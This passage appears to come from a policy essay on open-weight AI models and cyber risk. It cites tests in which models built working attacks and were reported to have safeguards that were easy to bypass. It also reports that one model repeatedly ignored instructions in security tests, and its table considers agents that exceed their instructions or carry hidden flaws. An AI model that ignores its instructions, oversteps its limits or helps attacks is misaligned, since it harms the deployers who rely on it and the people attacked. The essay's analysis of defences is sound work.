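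In computer security, the delay between closed and open models has given defenders time to find flaws. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic first offered Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. About five months later, the open model GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks at a similar level, and Anthropic's tests found the model's safeguards easy to get around. Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in this comparison, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for hacking at that point.

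Finding a flaw protects users only once they receive the fix. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October study in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users hadn't yet received them. Publishing a fix weeks before sending it to users therefore gives attackers the information and the time to use it.

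Attacks are becoming cheap enough that a company's defences need to limit what an intruder can gain, as well as make break-ins harder. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro in AISI's December tests cost about $42. The tests used simulated networks, and a real company may be much harder to break into. But even if real defences made a successful attack a hundred times as expensive, it would cost about $4,200, far less than the $20,000 the forger takes in the earlier example. The company could limit an intruder's gains by, for instance, requiring a second approval for any change to the supplier list.

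Ordinary defences failed in late September and early October, when attackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to the House report, which cites public accounts, the attackers used a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Banks have bigger security budgets than almost any other organisation, so a small company or a hospital is unlikely to do better alone.

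### Which approach do open weights refute?

Some measures that govern the model are pointless against some risks, and so are some that govern the system. Some people conclude from these facts that all governance of the model is pointless because anyone can undo the training, but the facts could equally support the same conclusion about the system, since the person who runs the agent can switch off every limit around it.

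| Risk from an open-weight agent | Measures on the model | Limits set by the deployer | Defences run by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer wants to cause harm | Withholding or filtering may help; refusals won't last | None, since the deployer controls them | Help if the target or a bank has them |
| Honest deployer's agent exceeds its instructions | Alignment training helps if it survives retraining | Help if the deployer sets them up | Catch some mistakes |
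| Stranger tricks an honest deployer's agent | Training lowers the success rate | Help, especially fixed rules on payments | Catch some bad payments |
| Developer hid a flaw in the model | Testing may find it | Limit the damage | Limit the damage |

Both claims are largely correct about what the forger controls, which includes the copied weights, the harness and any sandbox, but they are wrong when extended to measures that other people control. Retraining can't easily restore knowledge that the developer filtered out, and it can't produce weights that nobody published. The forger also can't edit the victim's supplier list without first breaking in.

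Both claims fail more badly for honest deployers, who don't want to undo anything. They still need a model that does what they ask. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in tests by the security firm Irregular. Better alignment training could reduce that problem for everyone who downloads the model and leaves its safeguards alone. So could a filter or cautious permissions that come with the weights. AISI says anyone can disable such additions, but considers them useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse. A small company with nobody to set up its own controls will probably use whatever came with the download.
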